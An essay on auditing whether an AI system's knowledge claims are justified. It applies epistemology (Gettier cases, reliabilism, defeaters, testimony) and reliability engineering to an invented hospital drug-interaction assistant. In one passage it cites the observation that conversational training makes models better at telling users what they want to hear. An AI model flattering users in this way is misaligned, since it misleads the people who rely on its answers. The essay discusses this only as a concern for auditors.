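# Auditing whether an AI system's knowledge claims are adequately justified

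## What it means for an AI system's claim to be justified

An audit of an AI system's knowledge claims examines whether there are adequate grounds for what the system states as known. A knowledge claim is an output that presents a statement as true and known, with or without a stated degree of confidence. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, output such claims constantly, and they tend to state the date of a treaty and the side effects of a medicine in the same tone. Whether a claim has adequate grounds is a different question from whether it is true. Most of the vocabulary for this distinction comes from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge and justified belief.

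Epistemologists mostly write about people, who have beliefs, but whether a program has beliefs is disputed. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found them divided over when a language model can be said to know something, apparently because they define knowledge slightly differently. An auditor can assess a model's claims without settling this dispute. *The Polite Liar* (2025) proposes assessing outputs by the role they play for the people who read them. If a model outputs "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data, the assertion is unjustified, regardless of what happens inside the model.

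The discussion from here on uses an invented example. A hospital uses a language-model assistant to answer staff questions about drug interactions. A doctor on a night shift asks whether a patient who already takes one drug can safely start a second. The assistant answers that the two are safe to take together, and the doctor prescribes the second drug. Some weeks later, an auditor selects the exchange from the logs and has to decide whether the assistant's answer was justified. The patient is fine, but that alone does not show that the answer was justified.

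### Being right and having grounds

*The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes William, who flips a coin and is confident, on no particular basis, that it will land tails. It does, so his belief was true, but he had nothing to support it. A belief can also be well supported and false. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) describes a job applicant, Smith, who has strong evidence that his rival Jones will get the post, because the company's president told him so. Smith believes it, but he gets the job himself.

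Both cases could arise in the hospital example. The assistant might have had no information about this pair of drugs and answered "yes" because most questions of that form in its training text had that answer. If the pair happens to be harmless, the answer is right but groundless. Alternatively, the assistant might have looked the pair up in the current edition of a respected reference work, which listed no interaction, and a trial published a year later might have found a rare and dangerous one. The answer would then be wrong, but it is hard to see what more the assistant should have done.

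For anyone who has to rely on the next answer, the lookup is a better method than the guess, even though an examiner with an answer key would pass the guess and fail the lookup. A system that habitually answers yes will eventually say yes to a dangerous pair, whereas one that consults a good reference work will usually be right.

Even if the hospital only wants correct answers, it has reason to care about the grounds for them. The doctor doesn't already know the answer, and at the moment of prescribing, the grounds are all that anyone can check. Some philosophers accept a lightweight sense of "know" that requires only true belief. In this sense, a teacher can find out how many students know the capital of Austria by counting the ones who write "Vienna", but only because the teacher already knows the answer.

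### Justified true belief and the stopped clock

According to the traditional analysis of knowledge, a person S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Philosophers call this the justified true belief (JTB) analysis. A. J. Ayer's variant, which Gettier quotes, replaces justification with "the right to be sure", and that is close to what the hospital's auditor wants to establish.

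The three conditions are not enough for knowledge. Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, mentions a man who looks at a stopped clock, thinking it is going, at the moment when it happens to show the right time. His belief about the time is true, but he does not know the time. Russell concluded only that some true beliefs are not knowledge. But if the clock has kept good time for years and the man has no reason to doubt it, his belief is also justified, so he meets all three conditions and still does not know the time.

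Four years later Gettier published two cases with this structure, and such cases are now named after him. According to *Gettier Problems*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they all involve a justification that is good but fallible, and luck that makes the belief true anyway. Philosophers have proposed many repairs to the analysis and agreed on none. One early repair adds that the belief must not be inferred from anything false. This handles cases like Smith's, where the reasoning relies on a false premise, but it fails when someone sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes that the field contains a dog, while a real dog lies out of sight a few feet away. That belief comes directly from looking, not from inference.

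An auditor mostly doesn't need a repaired definition of knowledge, since the audit concerns justification. Gettier cases still matter because they show that an answer can be correct and rest on a respectable ground, even though the ground has no connection to what makes the answer correct. In the hospital illustration, suppose a typesetter had pasted the text for a different pair of drugs into the reference work's entry, and the text happened to be true of this pair too. An auditor who compared the answer with the entry, and then with the facts, would find agreement both times. To notice the error, the auditor would have to trace the entry back to the studies behind it.

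### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified, and the disagreement affects what an auditor should collect. Internalists hold that justification depends wholly on factors internal to the thinker, so two people who are alike internally are justified in believing exactly the same things. Externalists deny this. *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives two readings of "internal", which can cover either what the thinker can reach by reflection or her mental life, whether or not she can reach all of it. Evidentialism, the view that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence, is usually considered internalist. Reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs, is externalist.

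In 1980, the philosopher Laurence BonJour described Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against his having this power. One day Norman comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York City. BonJour expected readers to agree that Norman is not justified. Some externalists respond with a case from Srinivasan that favors the opposite verdict. Nour leaves a dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot point to anything he did, but she is right because she registered subtle cues without noticing them. Srinivasan thinks Nour knows that her host is racist. Other externalists accept that Norman is not justified and add a further condition to reliability.

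A language model with an excellent record and no visible grounds resembles Norman, Laurence BonJour's example of a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for his beliefs. An internalist auditor will want to see what information the system had when it answered, while an externalist will want its track record. These terms don't apply cleanly to machines. A model's parameters are inside the machine, but it is far from clear that the model can consult them as a person consults her reasons, and epistemologists count a person's blood chemistry as external partly because she cannot reach it by reflection. It seems wiser to collect both kinds of evidence than to wait for philosophers to settle the question.

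### Having good grounds and believing on them

The word "justified" can mean two things. A person has propositional justification when they have good reason to believe something, and doxastic justification when their belief is actually based on good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Ingrid, who ignores a great deal of excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous, then superstitiously concludes that it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. She has propositional justification for her belief, but the belief lacks doxastic justification because it rests on the cat. *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar example in which Arthur justifiedly believes premises that entail a conclusion, but accepts the conclusion out of wishful thinking.

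Basing is the relation between a belief, or an output, and the grounds that actually produced or sustain it. An audit can easily miss a problem with basing. The hospital assistant might retrieve the correct entry, display a link to it and answer correctly, yet be built so that it would have answered yes with any entry or with none. An auditor who checks the entry against the answer confirms that good grounds were available, but not that the answer depended on them, which is much harder to test.

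### Defeaters

New information can remove or weaken the justification for a claim. Such information is called a defeater. *Epistemic Defeaters* (2021), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a bowl with "sugar" written on it. One is justified in believing that it holds sugar until the coffee tastes of salt. *Defeaters in Epistemology*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two main types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false, as when Mary believes that there is a sheep in the field and the owner tells her that he keeps none there. An undercutting defeater takes away the support for a claim without giving a reason to think it false. For example, a visitor to a factory sees widgets that look red, and then the superintendent says that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but looking at them no longer gives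 the visitor a reason to think so.

For the hospital assistant, a new report of dangerous bleeding in patients who took both drugs would be a rebutting defeater. A notice that the reference work stopped updating its entries on one of the drugs two years ago would be an undercutting defeater, which is easier to overlook because the notice contains nothing about interactions.

It is less clear how to treat a defeater that never reached the system. Some philosophers reserve the word for things the believer has taken in. Others also count outside facts, which they think can keep a justified true belief from being knowledge without making it unreasonable. Not every outside fact can count, because some are misleading. For example, a thief's mother may swear that his twin did it, when she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin. One proposed limit is accessibility. Gilbert Harman imagined someone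 who rightly believes that a friend is in Italy, while letters in which the friend pretends to be in San Francisco sit unopened in the mail. On one view, the letters count against the person's knowledge even though they are misleading, because they are so close at hand. A drug-safety notice that is in the hospital's own document store, but that the assistant's search failed to return, is rather like those letters, whereas a trial that nobody has published yet is not.

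### Four routes to an answer

How much of a claim's justification an auditor can check depends on how the AI system produced it. A language model can recall a claim from its trained parameters, take it from retrieved documents, get it from a tool, or reason to it step by step, and in practice models combine these methods.

Claims that a model recalls from training leave an auditor the least to inspect. Training stores what the model learns from text in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, without recording the source. The auditor can reword the question and check whether the answer stays the same. Fierro and colleagues point out that a model may name Berlin as the German capital in response to one phrasing and Hamburg in response to another. The auditor can also ask about related facts or, with access to the model and its training data, use methods that trace an output back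 to the training examples behind it. Whether any of this evidence justifies the claim is an open question. Fierro and colleagues list several possible justifications, including the model's own probability when it is well calibrated, and say that nobody has yet settled which are valid.

Retrieval makes auditing easier. Software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input. If the operator keeps logs, the auditor can read the answer alongside the search query and the passages, including their dates and editions. The auditor can also search the same collection for passages the software missed.

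A tool is a program that the model can call, such as a calculator or a database. The log of a call shows what went in and what came back, but Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that this is not enough to justify a claim. They sort tools into observers, which report on the state of the world (a sensor, a database query), computations, which transform existing observations by fixed rules, and generators, which produce new propositions, as another language model does. Common agent software treats the output of all three as observation. A weakly supported statement can therefore pass through a tool and be treated as evidence, although the tool has added no new observation and applied no validated rule of inference. Romanchuk and Bondar call this semantic laundering. In the hospital illustration, the auditor might find that a tool named "interaction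 checker" is only a prompt to a second language model.

The argument is conceptual, with no experiments behind it, and the strict scheme it recommends never counts a generator's output as more than weak support. A reliabilist would object that a second model with a long and good record on drug interactions does provide real support, at least if it tends not to make the same mistakes as the first. Observers can also be unreliable, since a database query returns whatever the database holds, however old. In either case, the auditor has to find out what actually produces the tool's output, whatever the tool is called.

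In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Suppose the assistant reasons that the kidneys clear one drug and the liver clears the other, so the two are safe together. The auditor can check both premises and can also see that the conclusion does not follow, because drugs can interact without slowing each other's removal (both may lower blood pressure, for instance). On the reliabilist account, a good inference justifies its conclusion only if the beliefs that went into it were justified, so the auditor must still trace the premises back to recall, documents or tools. The written steps may also not be the ones that produced the answer.

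### How an audit differs from a benchmark run

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and running one yields a number. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of obtaining and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and communicating the results to the people concerned. It distinguishes audits of the company that makes a model, of the model before release, and of applications built on it. The hospital's audit is an application audit, though it may well need documents that only the model's maker holds.

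A benchmark tests whether answers match its answer key, whereas an auditor has to state what would count as adequate grounds for a claim in the particular use being audited. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to be free to set their own metrics and criteria instead of validating the ones a company has picked. Their proposal covers the safety and security practices of leading AI companies, a much wider subject than knowledge claims, but the failures they consider include false medical information.

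An audit also draws on more evidence than a benchmark run, which covers only outputs. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors secure access to non-public material, including model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. They warn that even a rigorous test of one component can mislead when people take it for an assessment of the whole system. Anyone can run a benchmark, including the company selling the system, but an auditor should have no stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues ask for disclosure of financial relationships and for cooling-off periods when people move between industry and audit work.

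An audit produces a reasoned opinion that states its scope and level of assurance. The opinion should also state when it stops holding, because a change to the model or the surrounding software can make a sound conclusion misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and concede that the upper two are not yet feasible.

An auditor can still use a benchmark score as evidence. The score might show how often the hospital's model correctly answers a standard set of questions about drug interactions, but it will not show which edition of the reference work the assistant consulted on the night in question, or whether it consulted one at all. If the hospital kept no record of that, the auditor may have to report that nobody can now tell whether the assistant's answer was justified.

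## Whose justification is being audited: the system's, the user's or the auditor's

Suppose the hospital's auditor reports that the assistant's answer was unjustified. A sceptic may object that the auditor could not have found otherwise, whatever the logs contained. The sceptic argues that only a believer can have justified beliefs and that language models have no beliefs, so their claims cannot be justified.

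The premise about believers is hard to deny, but it concerns beliefs, whereas the conclusion concerns claims. A printed table of drug interactions has no beliefs, yet a pharmacist can still tell entries based on trials from entries copied from an older table. She is judging whether a reader has good reason to accept the entry. An auditor can judge an assistant's output in the same way, so the conclusion does not follow as it stands. The sceptic can answer that this replaces the machine's justification with the reader's. That is true, and whether it matters depends partly on whether the machine had any belief to justify.

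### Do language models have beliefs?

Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026), in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, define belief as the mental state of assenting to a proposition, and conclude that machines cannot have beliefs because they lack mental states. They think models also fail the other conditions for knowledge, because a model's written reasoning may show how it reached an answer but not why the answer is correct, and because training rewards accurate prediction rather than truth. They propose calling what models have instead of knowledge "knowledgeS" (the S is for "simulated"). Much of this depends on their definition of belief, which anyone who defines belief by its function will reject. Krzanowski and Lipińska also grant that reliabilism leaves room for knowledge in animals and machines.

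Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, base their argument on how models produce text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, picks one and repeats. True and false continuations come from the same probability distribution, and they claim that nothing inside the model separates the two. Researchers can test this claim by examining the model's internals.

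Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think we can't conclude that a model has no beliefs just because all it does is predict text, since a system's goal doesn't settle how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, and humans came to track the truth as a by-product, in some domains and some of the time. A model might likewise register whether sentences are true because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein present this as a live hypothesis and don't claim that any model does it.

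Their approach is close to functionalism, the view that what makes a state a belief is the job it does, such as responding to evidence and guiding action. In this spirit, Frank Ramsey showed how to work out people's degrees of belief from their preferences, and Donald Davidson how to interpret speakers by assuming that most of what they believe is true. Such methods are hard to apply to a model, which has no clear preferences and can't collect its winnings from a bet. On the other hand, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth, and they set four standards for it, all of which are matters of degree:

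- Accuracy: what researchers decode from the model should be mostly right on settled questions that the model ought to get right.
- Coherence: it should survive rewording and respect logic, so that a model that believes Paris is in France disbelieves that Paris is not in France.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work across subjects, for the locations of cities as well as the sizes of numbers.
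- Use: the model should draw on the representation when it produces its output.

A probe is a small separate model that uses a language model's internal state to predict whether the language model takes a sentence to be true. Early probes did badly on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell built probes that scored over 80% on a set of common facts, but Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the set contained no negated sentences. When they added some, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. The probes had picked up one of the many properties that went along with truth in the original sentences, such as being true and easy to verify online. This result counts against those probes, but it doesn't rule out that a better probe could succeed.

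A model could meet all four standards without having justified beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones but decided against it, partly because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth. An auditor who knew that the hospital assistant believed its answer would still have to find out what that belief was based on.

### The charge of bullshit

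Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, start from the model's relation to truth instead. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose definition is quoted in a Language Log post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. He says a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues distinguish hard bullshit, which attempts to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise, from soft bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. They argue that a language model's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program cannot care about truth and its makers designed it to produce text that looks like a statement of fact.

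A post on Springer Nature's community site, *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”*, presents an article arguing that it is a category error to apply Frankfurt's concept of bullshit to models, because he was describing agents who can know and care about things, and models are not such agents. Both sides agree that a model has no concern for truth, but they disagree about whether that makes it a bad speaker or not a speaker at all. Neither view implies that its answers are usually wrong. Frankfurt himself allowed that bullshit can be true, and a thermometer can be accurate without caring about temperature. In a careful human expert, though, concern for truth helps prevent errors. An auditor can't assume that concern in a model and has to look for something else that prevents errors, such as a search of a good reference work before each answer.

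### Five definitions and a survey

Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and translated each into a condition that a language model could meet. They then surveyed 105 people, who rated the definitions from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). About half of the respondents (roughly 53) called themselves philosophers, and 36% (roughly 38) called themselves computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagree" a rating of 1 or 2.

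| Definition | A model knows p if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief (Sartwell) | p is true, and the model is confident of p and of all that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief (Nozick) | p is true, the model is confident of p, and the model or its inference is partly interpretable | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
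| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| Intellectual virtue (Zagzebski) | p is true, the model is confident of p, and only truthfulness led it to p | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Successful prediction (Austin) | the model probably has true beliefs about p and about the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

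The translation may partly explain the heavy vote against Williamson's definition. Williamson holds that only truths can be known, but the condition about a "knowledge bank" does not require truth.

When asked whether language models know things now, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes. More people in both groups thought that models could know things in theory (24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists). The groups are so small that a ten-point difference between them means little, but the gap between 11% and 34% is harder to attribute to chance.

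Fierro and colleagues also tested some of the definitions on a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that platypuses are mammals and have fur. It also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore did not meet the true-belief definition of knowing that platypuses are mammals. It did meet the justified-true-belief definition, because it could give a correct step-by-step explanation, and the successful-prediction definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always right.

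Failing the model on true belief seems too harsh, because many people who know about the platypus would still say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that mammals generally don't. The justification test seems too easy to pass, since the model wrote its explanation on request and that explanation may have had nothing to do with the original answer. An auditor who writes that a system "knows" something should at least say which test it passed.

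### The person who relies on the answer

An audit can avoid the argument over whether machines have beliefs by asking whether the doctor in the hospital example was justified in believing that the two drugs were safe together, given that the assistant had answered yes. Nobody disputes that she has beliefs. Whether this one was justified depends on what kind of source the assistant was for her, and the two main models are testimony and instrument reading.

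Testimony is what people learn from being told. *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models* (DuVall, 2026) compares a friend with a long record of telling the truth and a new neighbour, each of whom says that the main road is closed. Reductionists think a hearer needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, so the hearer is justified in believing the friend but not the neighbour. Anti-reductionists think a hearer may trust a speaker unless there is reason for doubt. Elizabeth Fricker, a reductionist, holds that a speaker is trustworthy on an occasion if she is sincere and competent on the matter, and that the hearer should look for the best explanation of why she said what she did. For example, a friend who reports flying saucers may be joking, mistaken or right.

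An auditor can easily ask whether the hospital assistant is competent on drug interactions, but it is unclear what its sincerity would be if it has no beliefs to express. Anti-reductionism doesn't obviously help, because people usually get the benefit of the doubt on the grounds that they mostly mean to tell the truth and have to answer for it when they don't, and neither is plainly true of a program. DuVall concludes that a language model can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible testifier of the ordinary kind, so a belief based merely on its word is not justified. In a milder version of this conclusion, DuVall says that people can trust a model as a testifier, but only if they do a lot of work themselves.

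On the other model, the doctor relies on the assistant as a nurse relies on a thermometer. The nurse trusts it because it has proved accurate and she is using it in the range it was built for, not because she thinks it is sincere. Computational reliabilism extends this idea to software, justifying trust in a computer's results by the reliability of the process that produced them.

The comparison with a thermometer is imperfect. A thermometer measures one quantity and has its range printed on it, while the assistant will answer questions about almost anything, in the same tone. Its answer may also change with the wording of the question. The training that makes models conversational teaches them to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. Herrmann and Levinstein write that this makes models better "at telling users what they want to hear", a bias that would lead a hospital to discard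 a thermometer.

When the assistant quotes the reference work accurately, the doctor relies on the testimony of the editors who wrote the entry, and on the assistant only to find the entry and copy it correctly, so neither model fits the whole exchange. The assistant has to be reliable only at this much narrower task, which an auditor can check by comparing the two texts.

### Reflective and merely reliable justification

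Even if the assistant is a reliable source, the doctor may not understand why its answer is right. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) builds on the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which needs only a reliable process, as in reliabilism, and reflective knowledge, which also requires a grasp of the reasons that make the belief well founded. For example, an engineer can use the Pythagorean theorem because it is in a textbook, without having followed a proof that would let them explain why it holds.

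Hila thinks a society needs both. Commuters are right to cross a bridge without checking the engineers' calculations, provided the engineers checked them. People should therefore hold themselves to the reflective standard in their own field and monitor the reliability of their sources everywhere else. Hila believes language models can reliably pass on what humans have reasoned out, but cannot access the reasons or weigh evidence themselves.

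The worry is that users have less incentive to understand answers that are usually right, even in the field where others depend on their understanding. Fewer of them could then catch a model's errors, and the human knowledge that models draw on would get worse. Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a related concern, which they call Epistemia, "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment". Users had to judge the documents a search engine returned, whereas a model gives them one finished answer.

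A reliabilist would reply that looking up drug interactions has never involved much reflection. Doctors consult reference works because nobody can work out every interaction from first principles, and Hila's own account of the division of labour permits this if they check that the source is good. The worry seems more serious for the people who write the reference work. If they also start accepting a model's answers unchecked, nobody in the chain will have examined the studies. Hila accepts that the damage might limit itself, since people would have new reasons to think for themselves if knowledge stagnated.

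Hila's view that models only pass information on is also open to question. It fits an assistant that repeats a reference work, but not a model that produces a proof that is in no textbook but that a person or a proof-checking program can verify. Hila would count such a proof as knowledge only once a human understood it. Similarly, Hila holds that tools for explaining a model's decisions would let humans evaluate the model but would not give it reflective justification of its own.

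### What an auditor can examine either way

The assistant, the doctor and the auditor can have different grounds for the same answer. Suppose the assistant relied on the right entry, but the doctor did not know what it relied on and would have accepted anything it told her. Her belief then lacked good grounds, even though the answer had them. Or suppose the assistant looked nothing up, but the hospital pharmacy had tested it carefully and assured staff that it was right about common drug pairs. The doctor then had a decent reason to accept its answer. Some weeks later, the auditor may have read a new trial that shows the pair to be safe. The trial is an excellent ground for believing the answer, but nobody had it on the night the doctor asked. An audit opinion should therefore state whose grounds it is about, and at what time.

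The auditor can gather all the evidence for such an opinion without a theory of whether machines have beliefs. She can examine the logs and the track record, and she can swap the entry for one that lists a dangerous interaction and see whether the answer changes. She can also ask what the hospital had told its staff about the assistant and whether the doctor's screen showed the source.

Herrmann and Levinstein designed their coherence standard for a model's internal states, but an auditor can apply a version of it to the model's answers. The auditor can ask the assistant whether the two drugs are safe together and, in a separate session, whether they are dangerous together. If it answers yes both times, a functionalist will conclude that it had no settled belief about the pair, and a sceptic will conclude that the instrument gives inconsistent readings. Either way, the assistant's answer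 alone was not enough to justify prescribing the drugs together.

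## Reliability: how often the system is right in its actual use

Even if the hospital assistant never contradicts itself, it may be giving the same wrong answer every time. An auditor will also want to know how often it is right about drug interactions. Reliabilists hold that this rate decides whether its answers are justified.

### Goldman's account and its extension to software

The philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in his 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". He wanted to explain justification without relying on related notions such as evidence or reasonableness, so he based his account on beliefs, causes and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory as two principles. The first is that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process that doesn't start from earlier beliefs, such as seeing. The second is that, for a belief reached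 by inference to be justified, the inference must start from justified beliefs and be conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly leads to true conclusions when its premises are true.

Goldman didn't specify exactly what share of a process's beliefs must be true for the process to count as reliable. It can be lower than 100%, but presumably must be well above 50%. The share can be measured over the beliefs the process actually produces or over those it would produce in a range of possible cases, and for a new system the two can differ a lot. An assistant that has answered only three questions, all correctly, has a perfect record but may still be very prone to error.

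Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, works out computational reliabilism, the version of this view for software. On his definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it came from an algorithm that tends to produce true outputs most of the time. The rival view, transparency, justifies an output by showing the internal steps that led to it. In a large model nobody can follow all those steps, so Durán looks for evidence outside the algorithm. He calls this evidence reliability indicators and sorts it into three types:

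- Technical performance: accuracy and error rates, but also how the developers collected their data, validated the results and handled errors. The software of Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients overdoses, did badly here, with too little testing and cryptic error messages.
- Computer-based scientific practice: whether the developers built the concepts, theories and expert knowledge of the field into the algorithm.
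- Social construction of reliability: whether scientists and other communities have tested, debated and replicated the results, and whether they accept them.

For the hospital assistant, the indicators might include its test scores, pharmacists' role in deciding what counts as an interaction, and outsiders' attempts to repeat the tests. Durán doesn't say how much weight each indicator should get or what to do when they conflict, and he admits that this is unfinished.

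### The face classifier

Durán's main illustration is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 photos, of which about 1,120 showed people with no convictions. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random criminal above a random non-criminal, was 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that about 95% of the classifications were correct, which is a loose reading, but the score is high either way. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as a sign that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

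Durán thinks none of this justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network contained no information about either. The network did well on technical performance but failed on scientific practice.

This verdict is hard to reconcile with his definition. If the network really did tend to produce true outputs, it was reliable, and its outputs were justified no matter what theory of crime its makers had left out. Durán could reply that the indicators are evidence about whether the accuracy will last, and in a footnote he doubts that it would hold for a larger and more diverse set of photos. On this reading, the case shows that accuracy on one collection of photos is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere, which any reliabilist can accept.

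Even with a stable accuracy of 95%, a system can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose the network were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and the police ran it on the faces of 10,000 people, 100 of whom were criminals. It would flag 95 of the criminals and 495 of the other 9,900 people, so only about 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals.

### The generality problem

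It is unclear whether the process behind a particular flag is 95% or 16% reliable. Reliabilists call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in 1998 with a simpler case. Smith sees a maple tree through his window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple near his house. The process that produced his belief can be classified as perception, as vision, or as seeing a maple in good light, and each type has its own rate of true beliefs. Until someone picks a type, reliabilism can't be used to judge whether Smith's belief is justified.

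Some philosophers use psychology to choose the type of process whose reliability counts. James Beebe proposed starting with the information-processing procedure that Smith's mind used, then taking the broadest class of its uses that can't be divided into groups with different rates of true belief. Critics replied that this may leave several candidates, or a class so narrow that it contains only Smith's case. In that second case, the reliability would be 100% or 0%, depending only on whether his belief is true. Jack Lyons would specify the procedure completely, along with conditions such as lighting that affect it in a lawlike way, and he accepts that the resulting types are very narrow.

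Erik Olsson relies on common sense instead. People tend to agree on descriptions of middling generality (they say "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador"), and he suggests that they also agree on how to describe ways of forming beliefs. Martin Jönsson found some support for this when he showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had reached them. The participants converged on the same verbs, and their estimates of how reliable the characters' methods were correlated with their judgments of whether the beliefs were justified. This helps less with a language model, because people have no settled everyday vocabulary for how one produces an answer.

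Goldman came to doubt that a unique type is necessary. He describes Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots. Her friend Henry can tell that she has a fairly reliable technique even though he couldn't say exactly what it is.

### The operational profile

Engineers who assess software have to make the same choice, and they make it by stipulation. They state an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the questions and conditions a system meets in a particular use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the formula for a simple case, in which the program always responds to the same demand in the same way and the check for failure is accurate:

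probability of failure = Σ P(x) × F(x), summed over all demands x

P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and F(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. A language model may give different answers to the same question, so for a model F(x) can instead be the probability of failing on x.

In the hospital illustration, suppose the assistant gets wrong 1% of questions about common drug pairs, 4% of those about uncommon pairs and 30% of those about rare pairs. These figures are invented. The general wards mostly ask about common pairs, while a specialist clinic sees patients on unusual combinations.

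| Type of pair | Error rate | Share of ward questions | Adds to ward error | Share of clinic questions | Adds to clinic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1% | 70% | 0.7% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Uncommon | 4% | 25% | 1.0% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Rare | 30% | 5% | 1.5% | 50% | 15.0% |
| All | | 100% | 3.2% | 100% | 16.4% |

The clinic gets five times as many wrong answers from the same software. On the wards, rare pairs account for one question in twenty but nearly half of the errors.

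This is the core of Zhao's argument that reliability is a property of a system and its users together. The point is an old one in software engineering. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Zhao adds that users can differ in what they require, so a claim about reliability has to state what counts as a failure. The hospital, for example, would have to decide whether "I don't know" is one.

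Zhao also helped develop HIP-LLM, a statistical method for estimating the reliability of language models. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a specified number of future tasks without a failure, under a given profile. If the tasks are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A ward doctor who asks the assistant twenty questions therefore has a 52% chance of getting no wrong answers, while a clinic doctor who asks twenty has about a 3% chance.

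HIP-LLM sorts tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and then into subdomains. It uses results from one subdomain to help estimate reliability in others in the same domain, then combines the estimates using weights from the profile. It also starts from a range of prior assumptions, so it produces upper and lower bounds. In the experiments, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 90.9% of one set of reading questions correctly and 55.2% of another. A user with 90% of their questions from the easier set would get correct answers about 87% of the time, and a user with the opposite mix about 59% of the time.

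Those profiles are hypothetical, like the hospital's. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues used the sizes of benchmark datasets as a stand-in for real use, and Zhao presents a research agenda, not a validated method. A real profile is difficult to estimate because logs are incomplete, privacy rules limit what an assessor may read, and rare questions leave few records. Use also changes over time. Ward staff who find the assistant helpful with common pairs may start to ask it about harder ones.

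A profile can also be too coarse. Two doctors may ask about the same pair in different words and get different answers, so the assessor needs to know how people phrase each question and how often the system is right across those phrasings. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older and fairly small model, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If the hospital tests each pair with one neat sentence, it may learn little about how accurate the system is when doctors type brand names and abbreviations.

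### Whether the profile solves the philosophical problem

A hospital that wants to know how often its ward staff will get a wrong answer needs the ward's figure of 3.2%, which comes from the ward's profile. But that figure doesn't show whether the answer about one particular pair was justified. Suppose a ward doctor and a clinic doctor ask about the same rare pair, and the assistant handles both questions in the same way. It would be odd to call the ward doctor's answer five times as reliable just because her colleagues mostly ask about common pairs. The error rate for rare pairs, which is 30% in both places, seems more relevant.

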